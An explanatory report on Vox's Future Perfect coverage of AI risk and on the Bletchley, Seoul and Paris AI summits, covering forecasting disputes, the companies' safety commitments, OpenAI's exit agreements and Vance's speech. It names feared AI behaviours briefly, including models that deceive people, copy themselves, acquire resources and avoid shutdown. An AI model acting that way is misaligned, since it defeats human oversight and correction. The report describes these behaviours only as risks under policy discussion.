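# Vox Future Perfect's coverage of the international AI summits, 2023 to 2025

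## What Future Perfect is and how it reports on AI risk

Future Perfect is a section of the American news site Vox that covers large problems its editors think other newsrooms neglect. Vox started it in October 2018 to report on the world from the perspective of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find where money and work do the most good. It regularly covers poverty, pandemics, farm animals and AI, particularly existential risk from AI, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

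Governments discussed the dangers of AI at a series of summits. Britain hosted the first, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, and the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* defended it against much British cynicism. South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second, mostly online, on 21 and 22 May 2024, according to Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024). France hosted the third, renamed the AI Action Summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights A Shifting Policy Landscape* (2025) describes it from the attendees' perspective. The Japan Times (2025) took the new name as a sign that the organisers now cared more about rapid development than about managing risk.

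Searches turned up no Future Perfect article about any of the three summits, though Vox may have published some. This report can therefore compare the summits only with Future Perfect's wider reporting on AI risk in the same years.

### Origins, money and staff

In *Future Perfect*, a 2019 talk, Kelsey Piper recalled hearing rumours of the section at effective altruism's 2018 San Francisco conference, before Vox announced it. Dylan Matthews, a Vox writer who had covered the movement with some sympathy and some doubt, was there telling people about a grant from the Rockefeller Foundation. Nieman Lab's *Will Vox’s new section on effective altruism…well, do any good?* (2018) reported on launch day that the grant was $380,000 over 14 months. Matthews ran the section with the editor Elbert Ventura, and Piper and Abby Higgins joined as writers.

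Matthews told Nieman Lab that traditional news sections gave too little room to some topics with large effects on people. He contrasted the new approach with that of the oil magnate J. Paul Getty, who spent heavily on art without asking where his money could do the most good. Effective altruists usually rank problems by their scale, how little attention they get, and whether extra effort would help. Vox describes the section in similar terms. Vox's newsletter *The philosophy to shrimp pipeline* describes its subject as the world's "biggest, most neglected" problems, and in the sign-up notice for Future Perfect's own newsletter, Vox promises "the most efficient ways to solve them."

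Extinction ranks very high on a test like that, because nothing is larger in scale and few reporters in 2018 wrote about AI as a possible cause. A writer who applies the test honestly will spend more time on AI catastrophe than a general technology reporter would, even if she thinks catastrophe is unlikely.

The grant also gave Future Perfect more time for its reporting. Competition pushes most newsrooms towards quick pieces on the day's political story, and 80,000 Hours' *Kelsey Piper on whether journalists have room to write about important things* presents Future Perfect as an attempt to escape that pressure, using Rockefeller money that came with very little editorial direction. This may be part of why Future Perfect covered the summits so little. Daily newsrooms routinely cover events like a two-day meeting of ministers, but Future Perfect's funding meant it did not have to.

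Other donors followed Rockefeller. The *Future Perfect* entry on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, lists James McClave for 2020, Animal Charity Evaluators for 2020 to 2021 and the BEMC Foundation for 2021 to 2023. Readers also pay. In an April 2024 letter, Walsh, then the section's editor, asked them for recurring memberships and cited Vox's AI coverage as a reason to give.

The most important people for the AI coverage of 2023 to 2025 are Piper, Matthews, Sigal Samuel, Bryan Walsh and Celia Ford, a Future Perfect fellow in 2024. Piper had the longest history with the subject. She founded Stanford's effective altruism student group before she joined Vox, according to Improve the News Foundation's *Kelsey Piper*. Her interest in AI goes back to age 15, when she read a Harry Potter fan fiction by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone.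 The fan fiction led her to his blog, Less Wrong, and to the "rationalists" who gathered around it. She tells this story in The TED AI Show's *The magic intelligence in the sky* (2025), a rebroadcast of an episode from Vox's podcast series *Good Robot*, and adds that several of her housemates used to post on the blog.

Matthews came to AI as more of a generalist. His biography in Mother Jones' *Dylan Matthews* lists his main interests as global health, poverty, economic policy and arguments about philanthropy. He later left journalism for Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker closely associated with effective altruism, as Roush (2025) reported in *Vox senior correspondent Matthews is departing*. Open Philanthropy has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, and Coefficient Giving's *Dylan Matthews* lists him as working on grants for "abundance and growth" from December 2025. Walsh joined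 the same organisation as a senior editor and writer in August 2026, as Roush (2026) reported in *Walsh departs Vox for Coefficient Giving*.

### How the section handles a dispute about AI

Matthews (2024) published *Why can’t anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* in March 2024, between the Bletchley and Seoul summits. He began by admitting that he had written a lot about whether AI could kill everyone and still did not know where he stood. He turned to a study that had brought the two sides of the debate together and measured what happened, rather than interviewing one expert from each side.

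The study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, came from the Forecasting Research Institute, which tests how well people predict events. In 2022 the institute had run a large tournament in which AI experts gave much higher odds of extinction than "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events. Neither group persuaded the other. This may have been because the participants had not engaged with each other's arguments for long enough, so in April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and more time.

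The study recruited 22 participants. Eleven were sceptics, of whom nine were superforecasters and two were experts, and the other eleven were experts who worried about AI. Over eight weeks they read background material, argued online and on video calls, and made forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried expert 31. The central question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The researchers defined this as extinction or an extreme collapse, such as a population below one million for at least a million years.

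The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, while the median worried expert's fell from 25 to 20 percent. By the end, each camp could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain much of the gap.

The researchers also asked the participants to look for "cruxes", questions with an answer due by about 2030 that would change their minds. To see how a crux works, take a forecaster who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent and thinks some question has a 20 percent chance of a yes. In one illustration by Rosenberg and colleagues, a yes would raise her forecast to 3.37 percent and a no would lower it to 0.41 percent. The weighted average has to equal the forecast she already holds:

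0.20 × 3.37 + 0.80 × 0.41 ≈ 1.

So she cannot expect the answer to move her view in a particular direction. Two people can still expect their views to end up closer together, but only if they disagree about which answer is likely. The worried expert thinks the answer is probably yes, the sceptic thinks it is probably no, and the opposite answer would make either of them less sure.

The best question of this kind was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median pair of one sceptic and one worried expert disagreed by 22.7 percentage points. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would narrow this gap by about 1.2 points, or roughly 5 percent.

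Matthews reported these numbers a little loosely. He called 22.7 points the average gap, but it is the gap for the median pair. He also wrote as if the question had already narrowed the gap, but the 1.2 points are how much the researchers expect it to narrow once the answer is known. His conclusion still holds, because if the best available question about the next few years closes a twentieth of the gap, the disagreement is mostly about something else.

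Both camps put the chance of AI that beats humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100 at around 90 percent, so Matthews's statement that the optimists expected human-level AI to take longer is too simple. Their disagreement was partly about what would happen in the long run, after such AI arrived. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding the future, the median worried expert answered 2045 and the median sceptic 2450. Over a thousand years, and with a wider set of bad outcomes than extinction, the two camps' forecasts were close, at 40 and 30 percent.

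Matthews attributed the rest of the disagreement to the burden of proof. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, so they wanted strong evidence for sudden extinction. The worried experts started from the fact that cleverer species have often wiped out less clever ones, so they thought the burden was on anyone claiming that humans would survive alongside a superior intelligence. Matthews thought most people outside AI would side with the sceptics, but he could also see the other view, giving the Neanderthals as an example, and he left the question open.

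He did not mention a detail relevant to the summits, which is that six of the worried experts lowered their forecasts during the project. Three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, months before the Bletchley summit. The sceptics were not against action. One of them wrote that a 1 percent chance of 60 percent of humanity dying should draw the same policy response as a 25 percent chance. On that view, ministers did not need to settle the dispute before they met.

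Piper (2024) reached a similar conclusion in a newsletter of 7 June 2024. She discussed a long essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, who argued that AI able to do any remote worker's job might be only a few years off. She contrasted his view with those of Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus, two experts who expected diminishing returns from ever larger models, and called both sides "wildly overconfident." She wrote that the sceptics had repeatedly named tasks AI would never do, only for AI to do them. She also criticised Aschenbrenner's graph, describing its vertical axis, which ran from preschooler to automated researcher, as invented. She concluded that nobody needs to believe in human-level AI by 2027 to think that the possibility deserves a serious response from governments. She did not mention the Seoul summit, which had ended 16 days earlier and where companies had made promises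 about severe risks.

Matthews returned to the forecasters in Vox's *A tournament tried to test how well experts could forecast AI progress* (2025), whose full headline includes the claim that they were all wrong. He still called the institute's work one of the most promising ways to settle such disagreements. Future Perfect consistently focuses on how likely disaster is and how anyone would know, so its readers learn less about what a particular government agreed to on a particular day.

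### The charge of bias, and the OpenAI deal

Critics of effective altruism have long complained that it draws attention to the most extreme risks at the expense of ordinary ones. *AI Risks* (2023), an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, made this case weeks before the Bletchley summit. It argued that a powerful technology elite, some of whom were inspired by effective altruism, was spreading talk of doom, and that a dogmatic believer would sacrifice people alive today to prevent a prophesied extinction. The passage is about the movement rather than Vox, but Quartz's *Effective altruism is trying to save mankind from extinction* names Future Perfect among the places where people come across effective altruism, so the complaint extends to the section too.

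Future Perfect's choice of subject does tilt toward catastrophic risk. In his March 2024 article, Matthews mentioned biased systems, fake news clips and non-consensual pornography, then wrote that such harms "obviously pale" beside losing control of AI and everyone dying. That is true if such a catastrophe has a decent chance of happening, which was the point in dispute. The study he relied on also came from the same circle as Future Perfect. Open Philanthropy paid for it, and the foundation's staff and the wider effective altruism community referred the worried experts to the researchers. His article mentioned neither fact. These ties don't invalidate the result, since the study's purpose was to compare people who disagreed strongly, but the information would have been useful to readers. Matthews and Walsh both later took jobs at the same foundation, which makes the omission look worse,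 though it is no evidence that anyone slanted a story.

The verdicts are much more balanced. Matthews declined to pick a side, and Piper criticised the believers in imminent superintelligence as sharply as their opponents. The newsletter that carried her essay also covered a present harm, in an item by Ford on AI-generated sexual images and the sex workers whose bodies appear in them. Near the start of *Good Robot*, which Vox made with Future Perfect, a voice calls existential risk "an enormous distraction from the actual harms" of AI.

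By late 2026, critics were making two different arguments. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that the AI industry imposed the extinction story on the public. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, takes the danger seriously and faults effective altruists for being too close to the companies. Newton (2026), in *The AI safety vibe shift*, described existential risk as a former fringe obsession that everyone was suddenly talking about. If he is right, the subject passes Future Perfect's test of neglect less easily than it did in 2018.

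Vox also has a commercial tie to the industry. On 29 May 2024, a week after the Seoul summit closed, Axios' *The Atlantic, Vox Media ink licensing, product deals with OpenAI* (2024) reported that Vox's parent company, Vox Media, had signed a multi-year agreement with OpenAI. The agreement lets OpenAI train its models on Vox Media's archive. In return, according to OpenAI's *A content and product partnership with Vox Media*, Vox Media can use OpenAI's technology to build products for its readers and staff, including an improved gift-finding tool.

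Piper disclosed the deal nine days later, in a parenthesis partway through the argument of her newsletter on Aschenbrenner. She wrote that Vox Media was "one of several publishers that has signed partnership agreements with OpenAI" and that its reporting remained editorially independent. She did not give the terms or mention that the archive was part of the deal. The following year, Julia Longoria, the host of *Good Robot*, brought up the partnership on air and said she was not totally sure what it meant.

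## Bletchley Park and Seoul: governments and companies make promises on safety

About 150 ministers, company leaders, academics and civil society figures attended the summit at Bletchley Park, Britain's Second World War codebreaking centre near London, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Britain limited the agenda to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the time. On the first day, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to a joint statement, the Bletchley Declaration.

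China was one of the 28. It and the United States are the two biggest AI powers, and neither is likely to accept limits that the other ignores. In Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023), published before the summit, Anthony Aguirre called it "absolutely critical" that China play a leading role. Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute and had organised an open letter that spring asking for a six-month pause in AI development. He took Beijing's existing requirement that companies get approval for products like chatbots as proof that governments can slow a release. China sent a vice-minister, Wu Zhaohui. Security Boulevard's *AI Safety* (2023) quotes him as telling delegates that all countries, whatever their size, have "equal rights to develop and use AI."

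### What the governments agreed at Bletchley

The main warning in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) is of the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. The signatories were concerned that people might misuse a model on purpose, or that a model might not do what its makers intended, which they called "issues of control." They worried most about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and said that the models' abilities are hard to predict because nobody fully understands them. The declaration does not use the words "extinction" or "existential," but China, the United States and 26 other countries signed its warning of catastrophe. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted in The Oxford Scientist's *The UK AI Safety Summit brings consensus on risks*, took this as evidence of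 an international consensus.

The declaration imposes no specific obligations. Governments "resolve" to cooperate and "encourage" companies to be open about their plans, and each country may choose its own approach. The only commitment with a date is to meet again in 2024. Fortune (2023) found few firm commitments and thought this was normal for a first attempt and a compromise between rivals. Two days earlier, President Biden had signed a stronger measure, an executive order that went some way towards making companies test their models and share the results with the federal government.

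On 2 November, a smaller group of ten countries, the EU and the leaders of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta met to discuss testing. China was not included. The British chair's summary describes the result as an agreement to "state-led testing of the next generation of models before they are released." The session's own document, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is weaker. In it, governments recognise their "increasing role" in outside evaluations and plan to invest in testing "depending on their circumstances." It does not require companies to hand over models or to wait for test results before release.

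Britain launched the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks, and told it to have its tests ready for the models due in 2024. The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* reported that the United States and Singapore announced their own institutes at about the same time. Creating institutes was the most concrete result of Bletchley, because their staff can go on working after the ministers leave.

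Britain had also pushed the leading developers to publish their safety policies. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all did so five days before the summit. On the same day, the UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, which listed nine practices that such policies should contain. The first was "responsible capability scaling," in which a company assesses the risks of its models as they improve, writes down in advance how much risk would be too much, and commits to specific precautions at that point. The Oxford Scientist reported that outside experts thought the companies' policies were far from sufficient, and mentioned a review by 15 academics led from Cambridge.

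Finally, Britain commissioned a scientific review of the risks, which later became the International AI Safety Report. It chose Yoshua Bengio, a winner of computing's highest prize, the Turing Award, to chair the writing group. An advisory panel from the participating countries was to assist him. The review was meant to give governments a common account of the evidence before they argued about policy.

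Some participants wanted to go much further. They suggested turning the voluntary promises into law, treating certain models as dangerous until proven safe, and letting governments test models early in training. They also discussed an "infallible off-switch" for AI that runs critical infrastructure. The participants left all of these ideas for later summits.

### The dispute over present harms

Chan and Lawless (2023), reporting from Bletchley for the Associated Press, quoted Prime Minister Rishi Sunak calling the declaration "a landmark achievement." They also reported on a speech in London that day by US Vice President Kamala Harris, who argued that AI safety had to cover the "full spectrum" of risk, including harms that had already begun. She gave the example of an old man thrown off his health plan by a faulty algorithm, and asked if that isn't existential for him.

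Many academics agreed with her. In Science in Parliament's *The UK AI Safety Summit a 'historic moment or largely symbolic* (2024), Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute complained that the summit had in effect ignored a large body of research on AI ethics and regulation. He said researchers already knew about the present risks and had ways to deal with them, so he could not see why governments were so reluctant to regulate. The academic blog Crooked Timber (2023) gave examples of harms that the summit's idea of safety left out, such as people losing state benefits through an AI system's error and refugees being denied asylum because software mistranslated their testimony.

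Crooked Timber overstated its case in two ways. It described the summit as looking to dangers "hundreds of years from now," but many people who worry about these dangers expect them much sooner. OpenAI, for example, wrote on its recruitment page that superintelligence could arrive within the decade. The declaration's signatories also did mention present harms, listing bias, privacy and fairness among issues that were "critically important." Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest* (2023), a civil society newsletter, noted that these came before the passage on frontier AI.

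But the critics were right about priorities. The declaration lists bias in one paragraph, but its only programme of work is on frontier risk. The scientific report was also on frontier risk, so neither did much about bias.

The defenders mainly argued that frontier models are a different kind of problem. The Centre for Future Generations argued that such models behave in unexpected ways, that the consequences will get worse as the models become more capable, and that engineers will struggle to fix behaviour they can't explain. On this view, a summit on frontier AI no more neglects benefit claimants than a summit on pandemics neglects cancer patients. Ciaran Martin, an Oxford professor, made a more practical case in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes*. He thought the alternative was "nothing at all," and a repeat of the mistake countries made a generation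 earlier, when they let themselves become dependent on new technology without enough thought. Cuéllar (2023), in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, conceded that Britain had come nowhere near solving every problem but judged the meeting a real start.

Much of this dispute depends on whether attention to one danger takes attention from another. The participants at Bletchley recorded their view that it need not, and Britain gave its new institute a remit that ran from bias and misinformation to loss of control. That is some evidence for the defenders, though a broad remit is easier to grant than the staff time to cover it. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, also used the distraction argument, warning that November against letting speculative predictions crowd out nearer problems. The same argument could serve quite different ends, since Mittelstadt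 wanted hard regulation of today's systems and Clegg's company sold them.

Matthews's March 2024 aside about present harms is the closest thing to a Future Perfect view of this dispute, and it puts him close to the defenders. But he was only one writer, and he wasn't discussing the summit, which had taken place four months earlier.

### What the companies promised in Seoul

Six months after Bletchley, on the opening day of the Seoul summit, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the signatories, which included the main American developers, Mistral from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. Others joined later, bringing the total to 20.

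The text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces, is much more specific than anything from Bletchley. Suppose a company is training a model that might help criminals break into hospital computers. Under the commitments it would do the following:

1. Assess the danger before release and, where appropriate, during training. The assessment should cover what the model can do, where people will use it and how well the safeguards work.
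2. Set a threshold, meaning the point at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and explain how it chose that point.
3. Explain which safeguards will keep the risk below the threshold. These might include changing how the model behaves, or guarding its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy.
4. Write down in advance what it will do if the model reaches the threshold. It may continue only if it judges that the remaining risk is below the threshold. In the extreme case, where no safeguard is good enough, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all."

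Each company also made four supporting commitments: to keep improving its methods, to give named people the job of carrying out the promises, to tell the public how it is carrying them out, and to explain what part outsiders play in checking. Each company had to publish all this in a safety framework before the next summit, in France.

The difficult part is the threshold. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish two kinds. A capability threshold describes something a model can do. For example, one company's framework, reviewed in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), has a threshold for a model that can fully automate the work of an AI research team. A risk threshold states how much danger is too much. For instance, a company might decide that its model must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing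 a given amount of damage by more than one percentage point. If the chance was 2 percent without the model, the company could accept at most 3 percent with it.

Koessler and colleagues rightly consider risk thresholds more principled than thresholds based on a model's abilities, since people care about the harm itself. But someone has to estimate the chance of harm, and the two camps in the forecasting study that Matthews wrote about never came close to agreeing on an estimate. A company could therefore pass or fail depending on whom it asked. The Seoul text allows either kind of threshold, or a mixture, and requires only that it "should be possible to assess" whether a model has crossed it.

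The commitments leave most of the judgement to the companies. Each one sets its own threshold, with advice from governments "as appropriate," decides whether its model has reached it, and may withhold commercially sensitive details. The text contains no penalty and names no inspector. Bengio welcomed the promises and said they would "obviously" need regulation alongside them. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, hoped they would lay the foundation for national laws. Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI expected them to help the public judge whether a company was doing enough.

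Garfinkel's hope is the easiest to check. A few companies had such policies before Seoul. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three early ones and found that all had conditions for halting development if the safeguards fell short. By December 2025 there were many more, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded those of twelve developers. The summit therefore probably got companies to write down things they would otherwise have kept vague or private, although some might have done so anyway. That count doesn't show how many signatories met the Paris deadline, or whether signatories outside those twelve published policies.

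The grades were poor. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would score 54 percent, three times the median, which works out to about 18 percent. The graders also found the wording too vague for anyone to predict a company's decisions or tell whether it had kept its commitments. So although the public can now read the promises, it often can't use them the way Garfinkel had in mind.

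### What the governments promised in Seoul

Governments signed three documents of their own, collected in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Leaders of the ten countries that had joined the testing session at Bletchley, along with the EU, signed a declaration and a statement on scientific cooperation. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement the next day. China signed none of the three, so Zhipu was the only Chinese signatory at Seoul.

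The ministers described the dangers more precisely than the Bletchley signatories had. They named models that could help non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, and models that could escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. METR's test for self-copying AI, the best crux in the forecasting study, concerns nearly the same risk. The ministers also planned to work with companies and researchers to define when such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the summit in France.

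The agenda also widened in Seoul. Leaders described safety, innovation and inclusivity as "interrelated goals," and the ministers gave each its own chapter. The ministers also wrote of guarding against the "full spectrum" of AI risks, the phrase Harris had used in London. Her side of the argument had gained ground, and so had governments that mainly wanted their own AI industries. France later went much further in that direction.

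The leaders wanted to link their safety institutes in an international network. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) mentions sharing information about models, tracking incidents and building tests together. That could save a lot of duplicated work, and a test that several countries trust is harder for a company to dismiss. But the leaders called the network a "shared ambition" and gave it no budget or start date.

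Bengio's group had an interim edition of its report ready for Seoul, and the ministers asked for the final one before the Paris summit. The scientists wrote that experts disagreed about how likely loss of control was, a disagreement Matthews had covered in March.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI signed the Seoul commitments on 21 May 2024. Four days earlier, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) had reported on how the company treated people who left. Chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the company's "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI smarter than humans, had just resigned. Future Perfect had put Leike on its Future Perfect 50 list the year before. His first public explanation was just "I resigned," and Piper wanted to know why former staff said so little.

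She had seen the agreement OpenAI gave departing employees. It banned them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and even from admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it or broke its terms could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. For many people it was worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, confirmed publicly that he had given up what would probably have been a huge sum to avoid signing.

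Non-disclosure agreements are common in Silicon Valley, but Piper argued that threatening to take away equity people had already earned is not. She contrasted the agreement with her 2019 interview with OpenAI's founders, in which Greg Brockman had asked how to get "the right representation and governance" for a technology that would change the world. She argued that a company that wants outside oversight does not silence the people who know most about it.

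OpenAI replied after publication that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Piper's sources thought this was a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality." The next day Sam Altman, the chief executive, admitted that the exit documents had contained a clause about cancelling equity, apologised, and said he "did not know this was happening."

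On 22 May, while ministers were meeting in Seoul, Vox published Piper's follow-up, which appears on AllSides as *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees* (2024). She had obtained company documents signed by Altman. The papers that set up OpenAI's equity holding company gave it close to arbitrary power to take equity back. A separation letter signed by Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, gave one departing employee 60 days to sign a release "in order to retain" vested units. In a message to staff, which the blogger Hasnain quotes from the follow-up, Kwon acknowledged that the clause dated from 2019 and said that his team had noticed it only about a month earlier. Gizmodo concluded that the documents suggested Altman did know about it. His signature shows that he approved the papers but doesn't prove that he had read every clause, though signing such terms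 unread would also be worrying.

OpenAI backed down and wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled their equity and never would, and that it would not enforce the ban on criticism. It also promised to remove the ban from its standard exit papers.

Piper's article of 17 May does not mention the Seoul summit, and Vox is not known to have connected the two stories, but they are closely related. Under the Seoul commitments, each company decides for itself whether its model has crossed a threshold. If a company got the answer wrong, or lied, its employees would be the first to know. Piper wrote that it is hard to hold a company to account when its former employees "are restricted to saying 'I resigned,'" and that applies equally to safety thresholds.

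The episode doesn't show that OpenAI would break its Seoul promises, since imposing harsh exit terms is different from releasing a dangerous model. The company also changed the terms within days of the public learning about them, which is a point in favour of voluntary promises, because embarrassment can work where no law applies. But it worked here because somebody leaked the documents to a reporter. In June 2024 Kokotajlo and other AI company insiders published a letter about the risks at their companies. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that their specific charges were strikingly thin, and suggested this might be because their agreements still kept them from saying more.

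## Paris: the summit turns from safety to investment

In Seoul, companies had promised to publish their safety frameworks before the French summit, and ministers had hoped to bring proposals for deciding when a risk becomes severe. But the French organisers' programme left out any follow-up on the companies' commitments, according to *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI.

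### How France changed the agenda

The change began before Donald Trump won the US election. In July 2024, Pouget (2024) wrote in *France’s AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* that Britain, with strong American support, had focused the global conversation on risk. He thought Paris could change that, but only after working out an alternative.

Anne Bouverot, President Emmanuel Macron's special envoy on AI, led the preparations. She said there was no evidence that AI could escape human control. She had a point if evidence means a known case of a model permanently escaping its operators, but a government that waits for such a case will start preparing only after the first one has happened. In Seoul, Bengio's scientists had reported that experts disagreed about how likely a loss of control was, and ministers had listed it among the dangers to prepare for.

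France and India co-chaired the summit. Nelson (2025), who spoke at the Élysée Palace during the summit, lists five themes: public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety, the whole subject of the Bletchley meeting, came under trust. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* describes this as a move from an exclusive focus on safety to "action," meaning getting people to use AI. That slightly overstates the change, because leaders in Seoul had already put innovation and inclusivity alongside safety.

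The meeting was also much bigger. RUSI compares France's ambition to the annual UN climate conferences, and the columnist Parmy Olson counted representatives of more than 100 countries. Most of those countries have no company that builds frontier models. Their governments had good reasons to care more about access to AI and its effect on jobs than about tests on models made in California.

At the summit, Macron announced €109 billion (about $113 billion) of investment in French AI. Seeking that much money from investors gave him little reason to dwell on the risk of catastrophe. RUSI called the summit a successful fundraiser and described his aim as a third way between American and Chinese leadership.

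### Vance's speech

US Vice President JD Vance spoke on 11 February, in what PBS called his first major policy speech in office. He said he would discuss opportunity rather than safety, and noted that an earlier summit had "safety" in its name. His most quoted line was "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," which The Spectator's *Read* put at the top of its transcript.

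He began by arguing that people who meet to discuss a new technology are often "too self conscious, too risk averse," and that AI calls for the opposite because it could do so much for jobs, healthcare and national security. From the New World, a blog that supported the speech, quotes the passage at length. The argument has force because people die when a medicine is delayed, just as they do when a dangerous one is released. It works best for harms that people can notice and repair, since a country can then release a product, see what goes wrong and fix it. It is much weaker for the irreparable harms that worried the Bletchley signatories.

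Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) divides the rest of the speech into four priorities, the first of which was American leadership. Vance wanted American AI to be "the gold standard worldwide" and the United States to be the "partner of choice" for other countries (Boston Global Forum, *Four Pillars Roundup*, 2025). He also promised that the most powerful systems would be built in the United States with American chips (Garver, *Vance stakes claim to US leadership in AI*, 2025). If winning matters most, any precaution that slows development seems to help China.

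The second priority was to avoid excessive regulation, which Vance said could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off." He hoped to see a "deregulatory flavor" at the conference. He also argued that restrictions would "unfairly benefit incumbents." Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* summarises this as a suggestion that AI companies ask for regulation to crush future competitors.

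Safety rules can have this effect because much of the cost of obeying them is the same for every company. Suppose a testing requirement costs each developer $20 million a year. A company with $10 billion in revenue pays 0.2 percent of its revenue, while a start-up with $40 million pays half. The large company might welcome the rule despite the cost, because the rule removes a rival.

That is a good reason to examine who is asking for a rule and how they want it written, but not to reject rules altogether, since a rule that helps a large company can still prevent an accident. Lawmakers can also limit a rule to the most expensive models, which start-ups can't afford to train. And not all the incumbents wanted regulation. Nick Clegg of Meta, one of the biggest, had used the distraction argument at the time of Bletchley.

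Vance's third priority was to keep ideological bias out of AI, and he said the administration would ensure that American systems were free of it. He mentioned image generators that had shown George Washington as black and American soldiers of the First World War as women. Mannes, in *The Veep Speaks AI, but to whom?*, objected that every system has assumptions built into it, so no AI can be perfectly neutral. He also saw a contradiction between this promise and Vance's call for light regulation, because somebody in government would have to decide which outputs were biased and make companies change them.

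The fourth was a path to growth that would benefit workers. Vance was closer to his hosts on this point than his tone suggested, because the future of work was one of their five themes.

Vance also made a concession that most reports left out. Hodges (2025), in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, quotes him as saying that his emphasis on opportunity did not mean "that all concerns about safety go out the window." Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, wrote about the speech in *Emergency blog post* from the airport on his way home. He found the main themes roughly what people had expected and focused on the more surprising parts, including this concession and the warning about industry capture.

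### The statement that the US and UK did not sign

The closing document was the "Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet." Its signatories wanted AI to be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy," as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Paris AI Summit* (2025). "Safe" is the fifth of eight concerns, counting sustainability, and Olson found very little about safety in the statement's 799 words. *The Paris Summit* (Torchio, 2025) describes the aim as bringing AI into line with the UN's sustainable development goals, which are targets on matters such as poverty, health and climate.

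Ministers in Seoul had asked for the final International AI Safety Report in time for Paris. Governments had the report, but the Paris statement does not mention it, according to *Paris AI Summit summary*, a set of slides by Knott, a New Zealand computer scientist.

Published counts of the signatories differ. PBS reported more than 60 nations, SiliconANGLE 60 nations and Torchio 60 "actors," while the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *The Paris AI Summit* counted 57 states and bodies. Knott's figure of 58 countries plus some organisations is probably the best, because it matches Torchio's total if two of her 60 actors were organisations, and it explains how reporters arrived at 60 countries. China signed in Paris after signing nothing in Seoul.

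The United States and Britain did not sign, and they seem to have had different reasons. American officials expressed reservations about the text, and the Oxford institute, citing Vance's speech, attributed the refusal to his view that the world was too preoccupied with safety. But the statement contained very little about safety, so that can't be the full explanation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Washington was demanding that nobody even talk about existential risk. If so, the Americans largely got their way on that point and still refused to sign. In *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, Mowshowitz gave the American stance as a reason not to blame the French alone for the summit.

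Britain's stated objections were nearly the opposite. Its government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address the harder questions about national security. The Oxford institute suspected that Britain wanted to stay close to Washington and already preferred lighter regulation than the EU's. Both explanations may be true. Later that month Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which fits the stated concern about security and would also have pleased the Americans. Either way, the two refusals were not a joint rejection of safety.

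### Piper during and after the summit

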